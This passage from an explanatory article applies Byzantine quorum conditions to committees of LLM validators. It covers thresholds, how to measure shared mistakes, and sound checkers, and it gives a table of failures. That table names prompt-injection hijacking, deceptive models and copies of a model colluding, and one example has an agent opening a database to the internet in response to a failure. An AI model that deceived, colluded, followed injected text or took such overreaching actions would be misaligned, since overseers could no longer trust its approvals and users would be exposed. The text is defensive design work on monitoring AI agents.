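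The result follows almost directly from the definitions. It does not expose a mistake in the classical theory, since Lamport and colleagues had already warned that processors can agree on a wrong input. The result is useful because anyone who proposes a committee of agents has to state which of the four extras the committee relies on.

### Choosing the number of approvals

He and Yu develop the last option, a limit on shared mistakes. Let n be the number of validators, f the largest number that may be Byzantine, and q the number of approvals a change needs. Two further limits apply to the other validators:

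- e is the largest number that will approve the same bad change.
- u is the largest number whose approval of a good change will be missing or unusable.

The same validator can count towards both e and u, since it may approve bad changes and reject good ones. The threshold q must satisfy three conditions.

- Validity: a bad change can collect f votes from Byzantine validators and e from mistaken ones, so q > f + e.
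- Agreement: as in any Byzantine quorum, two groups of q validators must share more than f members, so 2q − n > f. Mistaken validators do not appear in this condition, because they vote only once.
- Liveness: all the Byzantine validators may stay silent and u others may be of no use, so q ≤ n − f − u.

If e and u are zero and n = 3f + 1, the only threshold that works is 2f + 1, as in PBFT. The table applies the conditions to ten validators with f = 1 and u = 2.

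| Mistaken approvals (e) | Validity: q at least | Agreement: q at least | Liveness: q at most | Thresholds that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 or 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 7 | none |

In the last row, a threshold high enough to stop a bad change is too high for a good one to pass. If an eleventh validator does not share the others' mistake, a threshold of 8 works. If it does, e rises to 7 and the threshold would have to be at least 9 but at most 8. Adding more validators with the same mistake doesn't help, because each one raises both limits by one.

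The conditions also show that an example by deVadoss and Artzt needs a limit on how many healthy modules can make the same mistake. Five modules drive a car. Four of them judge an object on the road to be a plastic bag and one takes it for a person, so the car drives on. With n = 5 and f = 1, only a threshold of 4 gives both agreement and liveness, and validity then allows at most two mistaken approvals from healthy modules. If the object is a person, at least three healthy modules have made the same mistake, because at most one of the four is Byzantine. The vote is safe only if the designers can rule this out. They could instead require all five modules to agree before the car continues, as deVadoss and Artzt suggest for very sensitive actions, but then a single faulty module can stop the car.

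### Measuring shared mistakes

The limits e and u come from testing, whereas the agreement condition needs no statistics. The operator gives a committee many proposals whose validity is known, and counts the mistaken approvals and missing votes. Suppose that in 500 tests with bad changes, no change got approval from more than three healthy validators. With 95% confidence, this shows only that more than three would approve a bad change in fewer than about 0.6% of cases like those tested. He and Yu warn that a few hundred examples cannot support a claim of a one-in-a-million failure rate.

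An attacker who knows which models are on the committee can look for the rare proposals that fool them, and an average measured over routine changes is a poor guide to these. The figures also go out of date when a provider updates its model. He and Yu recommend retesting within about 30 days, and immediately after any change of model version.

He and Yu have not yet measured e or u for a real committee. "The Honest Quorum Problem" contains a worked example with seven validators, but they state that its figures are invented. Their earlier preprint reports a test of a related system on 500 scenarios modelled on real infrastructure. A varied panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single agent. The panel added a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds. This is encouraging, but He and Yu built both the system and the test, and the safety results leave out ambiguous scenarios,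 where validators are probably most likely to be wrong together.

### When a checker can replace the vote

For some tasks, an ordinary program can check whether an answer is right. Byzantine protocols have long used such checks through a property called external validity, under which every correct node runs the same deterministic check and rejects any value that fails it. Cachin and colleagues include external validity in their definition of ordered broadcast.

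A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer, though it may reject some right ones. With a sound checker, the number of faulty agents no longer affects safety. A group of f + 1 agents is enough to tolerate f faulty ones, because at least one agent is not faulty, and if that agent finds an answer the checker can confirm, the other answers don't matter. Formal proofs can be checked this way, and so can timetables that must satisfy a list of constraints. School maths is similar, which helps to explain the results of Zheng and colleagues.

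The checker may run on a faulty machine, but it is deterministic, so ordinary replication protects it. Its main limitation is that it checks only the rules someone has written down. In one of He and Yu's examples, an agent responds to a connection failure by opening a database to the public internet. A policy program confirms that the agent has permission to edit firewall rules, but it has no rule about whether this is a sensible response to the failure.

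LLM judges can't fill this gap with the same certainty, because two healthy judges may reach different verdicts on the same proposal. Cachin and colleagues define a weaker property for such cases, which requires that at least one correct node found the value valid. Requiring more than f approvals ensures this, but with LLM judges it guarantees only that at least one healthy agent approved, and that agent may be wrong.

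### Which fault model fits which failure

An AI node usually has two parts, a model that makes a judgement and an ordinary program that signs the vote and sends it. If the model cannot reach the signing key or the network, the program can limit it to one vote per decision. A hijacked or deceptive model can still approve bad changes and block good ones, so it counts towards e and u, but it cannot equivocate. Designers should test that the model is isolated from the key and the network before they rely on this limit. If the model can run commands on the node's machine, it may be able to reach the key, so designers should count the whole node towards f.

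The table covers the failures discussed here. The BAR model, in the row on conflicting interests, is an option only if the designers know what each agent's owner wants.

| Failure | Fault model that fits | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| An agent stops or answers too late | Crash or omission | 2f + 1 nodes if delays are eventually bounded |
| Healthy agents give different acceptable answers | None, since nothing has failed | One agent proposes and the others approve or reject |
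| An agent makes a slip that varies from run to run | Epistemic, scattered | Enough spare votes to cover u |
| Several agents approve the same bad change | Epistemic, shared | q > f + e, with e measured on realistic and hostile cases |
| Injected text hijacks one agent, or one model deceives | Byzantine if it can equivocate, otherwise epistemic | 3f + 1 nodes, or a separate program that limits it to one vote |
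| Hijacking spreads through messages | Byzantine, with f counting every agent the message can reach | Votes without free text, and tested isolation |
| Copies of one model fail or collude together | Byzantine or epistemic, with all copies counted together | Several models whose errors differ in tests |
| One text hijacks every agent that reads it | None that voting can tolerate | A check outside the agents |
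| Agents serve owners with conflicting interests | BAR, or Byzantine if the interests are unknown | Incentives to cooperate, or 3f + 1 nodes |
| An agent gives a wrong answer that a program can detect | Any, including Byzantine | One sound checker and f + 1 agents, with no vote on the answer |
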